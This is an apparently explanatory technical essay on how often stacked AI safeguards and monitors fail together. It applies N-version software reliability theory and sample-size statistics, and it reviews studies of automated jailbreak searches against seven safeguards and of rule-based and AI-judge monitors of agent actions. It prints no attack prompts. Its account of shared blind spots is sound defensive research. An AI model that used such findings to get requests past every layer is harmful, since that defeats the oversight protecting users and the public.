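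The programs in one UCLA study had an average failure rate of 27%, though the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The students did their own testing in addition to the 200 acceptance tests, which were only meant to check that the programs were fit for the experiment. The longer UCLA specifications told programmers which algorithms to use, which Knight and Leveson thought left less room for diversity. The most experienced programmer in their Irvine group had more than ten years of experience, but that programmer's program had faults that caused joint failures with the program of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

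The most persuasive evidence in the reply comes from a repeat experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The group had developed the programs by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and it also rejected independence. But the dependence may have been weaker. Based on the rounded averages in the reply, groups of three versions failed at least roughly twice as often as independence predicts, compared with nearly 40 times as often in the original experiment. A better development process might therefore reduce dependence, but nobody had compared two processes on the same problem.

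Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular program. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

### Difficulty

Some inputs may be harder than others for anyone who writes the program. Knight and Leveson suspected this, and when they asked the students which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

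Programmers could write many different programs to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of all these possible programs that fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee call this share the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty.

Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a given input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². To get the joint failure rate in use, average this over the inputs in the proportions in which they occur. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

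p_AB = mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + Var(θ)

The mean of θ is the average failure rate of one program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if they failed independently. The interaction term is the variance of difficulty, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Two programs can therefore be dependent even when their programmers never met and shared mistakes only by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if version A fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so version B is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

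Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat each version half the time and the rest never do. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and if failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025%. But both versions fail a quarter of the time on those hard inputs, so the actual joint failure rate is 0.25%, which is 100 times as high. The next table compares this case with others in which each version has the same failure rate (all calculated from the formula).

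| Hard inputs | Chance that a version fails on one | Each version fails | Joint failures per million | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25 | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 250 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 2,500 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 |

Separate tests of the two versions would give the same result in every row, even though the joint failure rates differ by a factor of up to 200. In this simple model, the joint failure rate equals the rate expected under independence divided by the share of inputs that are hard. If 1% of inputs are hard, adding a third version that must also fail only halves the joint rate, whereas it would divide the rate by 200 if the versions failed independently.

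Program versions can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, nearly 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail, and the average failure rate is about 0.02%. Their distribution implies a correlation (φ) of only about 0.03 between two versions' failures, but both versions fail on the same input about 145 times as often as they would if failures were independent. Keeping a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs would take five versions under independence and 17 under their model.

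Majority voting can become less reliable with more program versions. If most programs fail on some inputs, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on them. A stack of safeguards doesn't have this problem, because one working layer is enough to stop a request.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that could have been drawn. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may have no failures in common, in which case they fail together less often than independence would predict. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, make the same distinction and then address the harder problem of predicting the reliability of a specific pair. A developer has one particular stack, so even a good estimate of the average for stacks of its kind would not show how often that one fails.

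### Layers that find different inputs hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams build by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate is

p_AB = mean(θ_A) · mean(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

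A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, as before, that 1% of inputs are hard for each version, but that the two sets of hard inputs can differ. Each version fails on 0.5% of all inputs however much the sets overlap, but the number of joint failures changes. If the sets are identical, there are 2,500 joint failures per million inputs. If a tenth of version A's hard inputs are also hard for version B, there are 250. If one in 100 are, there are 25, the same as if the versions failed independently. If none are, there are no joint failures.

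A pair that mixes methods A and B can't have a higher joint failure rate than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. Its rate can still be higher than that of two versions built by the better method if the other method is much less reliable.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between leaving teams free to differ and forcing them to differ, for example by imposing different programming languages. Engineers also go further by giving each subsystem a different principle of operation, as when an aircraft has several instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical effects. Yang paired an AI judge with a fixed set of rules, and the two failed almost independently. That pairing is closer to using different principles of operation than the pairing of two AI judges is.

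Another option is to run the same program on a slightly different input. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who took inputs on which some of the 27 programs had failed, altered them slightly and tried again. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to run the same filter on a paraphrase of the request, which would help with only some misses.

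How much forced diversity helps in practice is hard to judge. By 2001, several railway and aircraft systems had used diverse software with no reported catastrophe caused by a software design fault. But little data was public, and Littlewood and colleagues could not tell whether the same effort would have done more good elsewhere. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements.

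A developer who relies on different methods still needs to know the covariance. Littlewood and Strigini point out that measuring it directly on the finished system brings back the original testing problem. They add that a method's record on earlier projects predicts dependence no better than it predicts reliability.

### Test sets with few hard inputs

An input contributes to a single layer's failure rate in proportion to its difficulty, but to the joint failure rate of two similar layers in proportion to the square of its difficulty. The hardest inputs therefore make up a larger share of the joint rate than of the single rates, so a test set with too few of them will understate the joint rate more.

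Suppose two layers each miss half of the hardest 1% of requests and 0.5% of the rest, and their misses are independent within each group. The table shows the average test result for different shares of hard requests.

| Hard requests in the test set | Each layer misses | Joint misses per million | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in use | 1.0% | 2,525 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 275 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.5% | 25 | 0 |

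If the test contains no hard requests, each layer's measured miss rate is half its true value, and the measured joint miss rate is a hundredth of its true value. The tester could not detect these errors from the results, because the layers do fail independently on the tested requests. The correlation is therefore zero, and the joint rate matches the product of the single rates.

A small random sample of real requests can miss the hard ones. Of tests with 100 requests, 37% would contain no hard request, and of tests with 300, about 5%. Larger samples solve this problem only if the people collecting the requests know what hard ones look like or can draw them from actual use. Knight and Leveson mention a study of eight program versions by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. They suggest that people who write test data are likely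 to make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make. Similarly, a developer who has not thought of a kind of attack will probably leave it out of both layers' training examples and the test set.

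## How many trials does a given correlation estimate need?

The number of trials depends on what the tester wants to claim. Bruckers, Faes and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size guidance for surveillance data*, advise disease-monitoring teams to decide this before calculating a sample size, because estimating a quantity and testing it against a fixed value need different samples. For two safeguard layers that each miss 1% of harmful requests, a developer would need roughly 3,000 trials to rule out a strong correlation between their failures, 150,000 to estimate how often they fail together, and 180,000 to show that their failures are close to independent.

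The calculations below assume that each layer misses the same known share p of harmful requests, that the tester runs both layers on every request, and that the trials are independent.

### Ruling out a correlation when no request gets past both layers

Suppose a test produces no joint failures and the tester wants to claim that the correlation is below some value φ₀. With p fixed, each correlation corresponds to exactly one joint failure rate:

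p_AB(φ₀) = p² + φ₀·p(1−p)

Ruling out correlations above φ₀ therefore means ruling out joint rates above p_AB(φ₀), and the zero-failure bound gives the number of trials at 95% confidence:

n ≈ 3 / p_AB(φ₀)

| Each layer misses | φ₀ | Joint failures per million at φ₀ | Trials with no joint failure | Chance that independent layers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 19,000 | 157 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,900 | 274 | 6% |
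| 1% | 0.1 | 1,090 | 2,750 | 76% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 199 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 101 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 11 | 273,000 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 2 | 1.5 million | 22% |

Most of these trials provide no information about overlap. Out of 2,750 requests, a layer that misses 1% will miss about 27, and the test depends on whether the other layer catches all 27. If φ were 0.1, the other layer would miss about 11% of them, so it would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

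The same φ₀ is a much weaker bound when failures are rarer. If φ is at most 0.1, the joint failure rate is at most about twice the rate expected under independence for layers that each miss 10%, 11 times for layers that each miss 1%, and 100 times for layers that each miss 0.1%.

The last column of the table matters for planning because even independent layers sometimes miss the same request, and one shared miss fails the test. If the ruled-out joint rate is r times the independent one, independent layers pass with probability 0.05 to the power 1/r, which is 76% when r is 11 and 22% when r is 2. A developer trying to show that two 1% layers have a φ below 0.01 will therefore usually fail, even if the layers are independent.

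Independent layers are more likely to pass a longer test that allows some joint failures. For layers that each fail 1% of the time and a φ₀ of 0.1, 4,350 trials with at most one joint failure support the same claim, and independent layers pass 93% of the time. For a φ₀ of 0.01, the test needs about 98,000 trials, more than six times as many as a test that allows no joint failures. It can allow up to 12 joint failures, and independent layers pass it 81% of the time.

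### Estimating the joint rate

A developer may want an actual estimate of the joint failure rate instead of an upper limit. Its precision depends almost entirely on how many joint failures the tester sees. If the test produces k of them, chance makes that number vary by about √k from one test to the next, so the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√k of the estimate in each direction. Setting this to one half gives

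k = (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15

The number of trials is then about 15.4 divided by the joint rate. The next table gives it for three correlations.

| Each layer misses | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 | 790 | 260 |
| 1% | 154,000 | 14,100 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 15.4 million | 152,000 | 30,700 |

Stacks whose layers fail together more often take fewer trials to measure. At a 1% miss rate, a few thousand trials give a usable estimate for layers with a φ of 0.5, while independent layers need about 50 times as many. Each tenfold fall in the miss rate raises the requirement about tenfold when φ is well above p, and a hundredfold when the layers are independent.

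These counts are slightly too low, because with few joint failures an exact interval extends further above the estimate than below it. With 15 joint failures in 154,000 trials, the estimate is 0.97 per 10,000, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.6. Getting the upper end within 50% of the estimate takes 24 joint failures, or about 240,000 trials if two layers fail independently at 1% each. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 joint failures and nearly a million trials.

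The same reasoning applies to estimating φ, which is the joint rate on another scale. Estimating a true φ of 0.1 to within 0.05 takes about 3,500 trials for layers that each miss 10%, 17,000 for layers that each miss 1%, and 155,000 for layers that each miss 0.1%.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "independent"

Testers often check for dependence with a significance test of whether the layers shared more misses than independent layers plausibly would. A non-significant result does not establish that the layers fail independently.

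Suppose two layers each miss 1% of requests, their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.1, and a tester tries 1,000 requests. If the layers were independent, about 10% of such tests would still produce at least one joint failure, so it takes two to reach significance at the usual 5% level. With a correlation of 0.1, the tester should expect only about one joint failure and has a 70% chance of seeing none or one. Most tests of this size would therefore fail to detect this strong dependence.

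*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found that psychologists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Of 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in medical AI, where researchers declare a model fair because the difference between two groups of patients wasn't significant. Small samples and rare events make the mistake more likely.

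No amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They choose limits in advance, calculate a 90% confidence interval, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure is effectively two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its limit.

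### How many trials near-independence takes

The odds ratio is a convenient measure for this purpose. It equals 1 when the layers fail independently, and a tester might decide that anything between one half and 2 is close enough. If two layers each have a 1% miss rate, an odds ratio of 2 means they fail together about 1.96 times as often as independent layers would, which corresponds to a φ of just under 0.01.

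The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so that one half and 2 lie equally far from independence, at −0.693 and +0.693. If a, b, c and d are the counts in the four cells of the two-by-two table, the variance of the estimated logarithm is approximately

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

Under independence, the expected counts are np² for joint failures, np(1−p) for each of the two cells where one layer fails, and n(1−p)² for the rest. Adding their reciprocals gives a variance of 1/(n[p(1−p)]²), and so a standard error of

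1 / (√n · p(1−p))

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The estimate itself also varies, and the tester wants the interval to stay within both limits 80% of the time. That leaves a 10% chance of crossing each limit, which adds 1.282 standard errors. The distance from independence to a limit therefore has to be at least 2.93 standard errors, and solving for n gives

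n = (2.93 / 0.693)² / [p(1−p)]² ≈ 17.8 / [p(1−p)]²

The table also gives the result for narrower limits.

| Each layer misses | Odds ratio within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 | 6,400 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 182,000 | 531,000 | 1.75 million |
| 0.1% | 17.9 million | 52 million | 172 million |

The formula agrees with published ones. *On sample size calculation based on odds ratio in clinical trials* (2002) derives sample sizes for several kinds of test, including equivalence, and assesses them by simulation. Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test Odds Ratio*, uses a textbook formula for comparing two groups of patients. That formula reduces to the one above if one group is the requests that the first layer misses and the other is the requests it stops.

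Some methods for paired yes-or-no data don't measure how often two safeguards fail together. The guidance by Bruckers and colleagues, for instance, covers the difference between two dependent proportions. For safeguards, that would test whether one layer misses more requests than the other, but not whether they miss the same ones.

Approximations like these become unreliable when a cell of the table is nearly empty, and Watson and colleagues suggest an expected count of at least five in each cell. The factor-of-2 test satisfies this rule, with about 18 joint failures expected at a 1% miss rate. But summing the probabilities of the possible joint failure counts gives about a 75% chance of passing, compared with 80% from the approximation. With 200,000 trials, the chance is 82%.

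All these counts also assume a true odds ratio of exactly 1. If it is 1.3, still well within the limits, the published formula gives about 366,000 trials at a 1% miss rate, twice as many as before.

The number of trials grows quickly because a joint failure requires both layers to miss, and each miss is rare. For comparison, Watson and colleagues calculate how many patients are needed to show that a model detects a disease equally well in two groups. That number rises about tenfold, from 3,100 to 30,700, as the share of patients with the disease falls from 10% to 1%. The same fall in each layer's miss rate, p, multiplies the number of trials by about 80, and the next tenfold fall multiplies it by nearly 100.

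### The choice of measure and limits

Comparing the second layer's success rates instead of its failure rates makes the test appear to need far fewer trials. In one example from Watson and colleagues, a model detects 75% of cases. Showing that the ratio of its detection rates in two groups is between 0.80 and 1.25 takes about 1,200 patients. Showing that the ratio of its miss rates is in the same range takes 11,100 patients, and showing this for the odds ratio takes 19,700.

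An equivalence test that compares catch rates would be useless for safeguards. If two layers each miss 1% of requests and their failures have a φ of 0.1, the second layer catches about 89% of the requests that the first one misses and 99% of those the first one stops. The ratio of these catch rates is 0.90, well inside the equivalence limits, so the two rates would count as equivalent in a large enough test. Yet the layers fail together 11 times as often as independence predicts.

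Yang ran an equivalence test on real safeguards, the rule set and four AI judges that check an agent's proposed actions. He set the limits for the odds ratio at 0.5 and 2 before calculating any equivalence result, but he already knew the odds ratios from an earlier set of judge verdicts. He kept the limits even though one of those ratios, 2.19, was outside them. He paired the rule set with each judge, and none of the four pairs passed. For three of the pairs, 560 dangerous actions were too few for the interval to fit between the limits even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

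That is roughly what the formula predicts. When the miss rates differ, p_A(1−p_A)·p_B(1−p_B) replaces [p(1−p)]². The rule set missed about 13% of dangerous actions, and pairing it with a judge that missed 10.5% would require about 1,600 trials. One judge missed only 1.4% when referrals to a human counted as catches, and pairing it with the rule set would require about 11,000 trials. The 90% interval for that pair ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

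The fourth pair had enough failures to pass, but its interval, 0.36 to 1.35, crossed the lower limit. Yang therefore could not rule out the favorable possibility that the two layers fail together less than half as often as independent layers would. When he counted referrals as misses, the interval moved just inside the limits, but the result no longer held after he corrected for having tested four pairs.

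A safety claim needs only the upper limit. Lakens describes a one-sided version of the test that drops the lower limit, and two of Yang's four pairs would have passed it with an upper limit of 2, before any correction for testing several pairs. Passing a limit chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence. Testers who plan for a one-sided test can save many trials. The 98,000-trial test with up to 12 joint failures is a one-sided test of nearly the same limit, and it needs about half as many trials as the two-sided test, which needs the rest to show that the layers don't fail together unusually rarely.

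### Why φ misleads when failures are rare

The correlation seems to offer a way around these numbers, because the formula for its standard error does not include p. Statisticians test a two-by-two table for dependence with chi-squared, which equals nφ². Cougoul, Bailly and colleagues (2019), in *Rarity of microbial species*, use this relation to work out which pairs of rare microbes a study can test for association. It implies that when two layers are independent, the estimated φ has a standard error of about 1/√n. With 1,000 trials, that is about 0.03, which seems precise because textbooks treat a correlation of 0.1 as small.

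But for rare failures 0.03 is a large correlation, because a φ of about p doubles the joint rate. Getting the standard error down to p takes about 1/p² trials, which is 10,000 for layers that miss 1% and a million for layers that miss 0.1%. Getting the 95% interval to within p on either side takes nearly four times as many. Independent layers produce one joint failure on average in 1/p² trials, so a test large enough to notice a doubling through φ is also large enough to start counting joint failures, and estimating φ doesn't reduce the number of trials needed compared with measuring the joint rate directly.

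The formula for the estimate shows why. With k joint failures in n trials and a known p,

estimated φ = (k/n − p²) / (p(1−p))

Only k comes from the test. The next table shows the results a tester could see after 1,000 trials with two 1% layers, and the chance of each result if the layers are independent and if their φ is 0.1.

| Joint failures seen | Estimated φ | Chance if φ = 0 | Chance if φ = 0.1 |
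|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 90% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 3 or more | 0.29 or more | 0.02% | 10% |

A test of this size cannot return a correlation estimate between −0.01 and 0.09. A single request on which both safeguards fail moves the estimate from −0.01, slightly better than independence, to 0.09, which corresponds to ten times as many joint failures as expected under independence.

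With no joint failures, the estimate is always −p/(1−p), just below zero, whatever the true correlation. For two layers that each fail 1% of the time, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors after 1,000 trials is about −0.07 to 0.05. The lower part of that range is impossible, because φ can't be below −0.01 for these layers. The upper limit is far too low, which makes the result look more reassuring than it is. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 trials without a joint failure are consistent with a joint failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.29.

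Cougoul and colleagues encountered the lower limit when studying microbes. Two rare species will seldom appear in the same sample even if they have no effect on each other, so never finding them together can't show that one excludes the other. In simulated communities with realistic numbers of rare species, at least half of all pairs could never have shown a significant negative association, and more than 90% couldn't when the proportion of rare species was highest. By the same criterion, a tester with two layers that each fail 1% of the time needs about 38,000 trials before seeing no joint failures would be significant evidence that the layers fail together less often than independent layers do.

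A single joint failure can mislead in the other direction. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* notes that the ratio of observed to expected joint occurrences becomes unduly large for very rare diseases, and sets a threshold of one expected joint occurrence for the pairs it studies. Two layers that each fail in 1% of trials reach that threshold at 10,000 trials, and two that each fail in 0.1% reach it at a million. With fewer trials, even one joint failure makes the ratio greater than 1.

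Equivalence tests on φ have the same problems. Lakens also gives a procedure for correlations, which works well for ordinary continuous measurements. By its formula, about 850 trials are enough to show that a correlation lies between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of how rare the failures are. For two layers that each fail 1% of the time, a test of that size passes whenever it produces no joint failure. If the true φ is 0.1, this happens about 39% of the time, although the procedure is supposed to pass such layers no more than 5% of the time.

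Yang saw a similar failure with real data. His second equivalence test checked whether φ lay between −0.30 and 0.30, a limit he took from the smallest correlation in an earlier study. All four pairs of the rule set with a judge passed. But he had also planned to run the same test on pairs of judges, which he knew to be dependent, and one of these passed too, despite an odds ratio of 8.5. He concluded that the limit couldn't be used to certify anything. The judge pair passed because one judge rarely missed, which kept φ low however much the misses overlapped.

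Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, recommend the odds ratio over φ because the layers' individual failure rates limit how large φ can be but do not limit the odds ratio. The odds ratio is a better scale for setting limits, but using it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The sample sizes they give for detecting a difference between two equal-sized groups rise as the outcome becomes rarer and as the odds ratio gets closer to 1. When half the subjects have the outcome, detecting an odds ratio of 3 takes 116 subjects and detecting one of 1.22 takes 3,188. When a tenth have it, the numbers are 200 and 8,168.

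### Unknown failure rates and longer stacks

In practice, the tester has to estimate p from the same trials. This makes little difference in a test long enough to establish near-independence. With 182,000 trials, each layer with a 1% failure rate misses about 1,800 requests, which is enough to estimate that rate to within about 5% of its value. The formula for the odds ratio already allows for this uncertainty.

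Uncertainty in the individual miss rates matters more in the short test that rules out a φ of 0.1. After 2,750 trials the tester has seen only about 27 misses per layer, so either layer's true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the measured one. If both layers really miss 0.7% of requests instead of 1%, the same result of no joint misses is consistent with a φ of up to 0.15. The tester can avoid this problem by reporting the upper limit on the joint miss rate, about 1,090 per million, which doesn't depend on the individual rates.

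Overestimating p can also leave a test with too few trials. If the layers turn out to miss 0.5% of requests instead of 1%, the factor-of-2 test needs about 720,000 trials instead of 182,000. Improving both layers halfway through testing can therefore leave the developer further from showing that the layers are independent.

With three independent layers, the joint failure rate is p³ instead of p². If each layer misses 1% of requests, all three fail together on one request in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the whole stack fails no more often than that takes three million trials without a failure, and independent layers would pass this test only 5% of the time. Estimating the rate to within 50% takes about 15 million trials. If each layer misses 10%, the test takes 3,000 trials and the estimate about 15,000, which most developers could run.

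Testing the layers in pairs does not avoid this problem. Suppose that 100 requests in a million defeat all three 1% layers, and that no other request defeats more than one. Each pair then fails together on 100 requests in a million, exactly as often as if the layers were independent, so its odds ratio is 1 and its φ is 0. A tester could confirm near-independence for each pair with about 182,000 trials, yet all three layers would fail together 100 times as often as they would if independent. A tester who ran requests through all three layers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one get through within 30,000 trials.

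## What have measurements on AI safeguards found, and how precise are they?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often AI safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards with 100 harmful requests, and Yang tested five safeguards on 560 dangerous actions. Samples of this size are large enough to detect strong dependence between safeguards that fail often, but too small to show that two safeguards are nearly independent.

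### Separate attacks on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed built their main stack around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that refuses relatively few harmful requests. Two of the safeguards look for unusual text in the prompt, and two are probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Another is a guard model, a separate model that checks both the prompt and the answer. The last two are a system prompt that encourages refusal and an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

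For each of the 100 requests, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get a harmful answer past the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this search three times against each safeguard and three times against the bare model, which gave 300 attempts for each. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Shared vulnerability is the extent to which separate attacks, each tuned to one safeguard, succeed on the same requests. The prompts that succeed may be completely different.
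- Failure on the same prompt is what the identity for the joint rate requires. Both safeguards receive identical text.
- Failure of the assembled stack is the share of requests on which the search succeeds when it attacks all the layers at once.

None of these can be calculated from the others. For example, an attacker might be able to defeat each safeguard separately on the same request, but only with prompts that another safeguard would catch.

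Correlations for shared vulnerability were about as high between different safeguards as between repeated runs against the bare model, where no safeguard could have caused any agreement. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's three runs against the bare model, the pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026. The experiment could not detect a difference that small, because the three values used to calculate 0.620 spanned a range of 0.094 and the 95% intervals for single pairs had a median width of 0.343. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing an interval to 0.026 on each side would take about 4,400 requests instead of 100.

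Safeguards seem to agree mostly because requests differ in difficulty, with some getting answered easily whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards share nothing except the difficulty of the requests. It predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Difficulty may also explain some of the remaining correlation, because it was measured crudely. Each request was run only three times against the bare model, so it could have only four possible success rates.

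The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations (φ) of only 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values do not by themselves show that the guard model fails almost independently of the others. The guard model let through only 3% of attempts, while one of the text filters let through 72%. With failure rates that far apart, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The measured value for this pair was 0.110, as expected if every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

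### The same prompts and the whole stack

To measure failures on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the 800 final prompts from all eight searches through every safeguard and the bare model. Two of the seven safeguards blocked none of the prompts, one blocked 7, and another blocked 30. The guard model blocked 786.

The two safeguards that blocked nothing had a φ of exactly 1 with each other and with the bare model, because each failed whenever the model itself gave a harmful answer and only then. Without the bare model's results, a reader might mistake this correlation for shared blind spots. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation could be predicted to within 0.04 from how closely each safeguard matched the bare model. These figures come from a single run, so nobody knows how much they would vary between runs.

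The next table shows the results when the search attacked several layers together. The predicted rate is the share of requests on which the separate attacks had defeated every layer in the stack.

| Stack | Predicted failures | Measured failures | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
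| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Every stack without the guard model failed significantly more often than predicted by multiplying its layers' separate failure rates. For the six layers other than the guard model, the predicted rate was 14%, while the measured rate had a 95% interval of 51% to 62%. These six layers together did better than the best of them alone, but none of the four pairs did. The full stack failed on 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone on 9, a difference too small to show whether the other six layers add anything to the guard model.

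Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. Chance in the search could also produce much of it. The search succeeds on about 74% of requests against the bare model, and with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a failure rate of 67% for two layers that do nothing, although a single attack on them would succeed 74% of the time. That gap of 7 percentage points is close to the gaps for the four pairs, which are 7 to 9 points. For six layers that do nothing, the prediction would fall to roughly half. (Both figures are calculations from the published estimates, and the second relies on the fitted model of difficulty.)

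The layers interact in at least one way. On 100 harmless prompts, which involved no search, the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer refused on its own. Whatever caused the gap in the attack results, failure rates from separate attacks made the full stack look safer than it was.

An earlier version of this work found the opposite. Separate attacks on six layers predicted a 19% failure rate, but a direct attack on the combined layers never succeeded. The two versions set the safeguards' thresholds differently. The newer search also starts from prompts that already work against the model without safeguards, which probably makes it better at finding a prompt that passes every layer. An attack on a whole stack may therefore fail because the search was weak.

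Yang cites the earlier version, *Layered LLM defenses as an ensemble*, as the closest previous measurement, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 across 15 pairs. It shares two authors, the model, the 100 requests and the seven kinds of safeguard with the newer paper, so the two should count as one study. The newer correlations are the better guide because Alotaibi and Ahmed report a defect in an earlier version. Some searches used the same random numbers, so attacks on two safeguards that didn't affect the search would repeat each other.

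### Rules and AI judges

One of the five layers in Yang's study is a set of hand-written rules that match patterns in the text of an agent's proposed action. The other four are chat models acting as judges, three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI. All five judged the same actions, so the results measure how often they fail together on the same input. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

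The table counts a referral to a human as a catch. The expected numbers, calculated from each layer's misses, assume independence.

| Pair | Misses of each | Joint misses expected | Joint misses seen | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 49 | 1.21 |
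| OpenAI judge and Sonnet | 8 and 95 | 1 | 5 | 1.57 |
| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 13 | 10 | 2.13 |
| Rules and OpenAI judge | 75 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.80 |

Haiku and Opus both missed 5.2% of actions, with an exact 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7.4%. Even the lower end is about three times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules and Opus both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected, but that estimate is based on only seven missed actions. Its interval is 0.5% to 2.6%, which is from about a third of the expected rate to nearly twice it.

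The last column is Yang's own measure. He asks how many independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, would produce the same joint miss rate. The average is taken on a logarithmic scale:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / mean of ln(each layer's miss rate)

For Haiku and Opus, n_mult is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.32. Two independent layers would score 2. Two layers with equal miss rates would score 1 if they always failed together, because the second would add nothing. The minimum is higher if the miss rates differ. It is 1.41 for the OpenAI judge and Sonnet, so their score of 1.57 indicates less independence than the same score would for two layers with equal miss rates. When miss rates are equal, n_mult is 2 minus the ρ that *CivicShield* uses to correct for correlation, which makes ρ about 0.68 for Haiku and Opus.

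Adding more judges helped only a little. The four together were worth 1.79 independent layers, or 1.65 if referrals count as misses. Using different companies' models didn't solve the problem either. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on 431 of the actions. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

The rules look much more promising as a second layer, but the equivalence tests failed, so Yang could not claim that the rules fail independently of the judges. The 90% interval for the odds ratio between the rules and Opus was 0.37 to 1.79, and testing this pair properly would take about 1,600 actions, nearly three times as many as he had. Passing the looser test on φ is not good evidence of independence, because a clearly dependent pair of judges also passed it.

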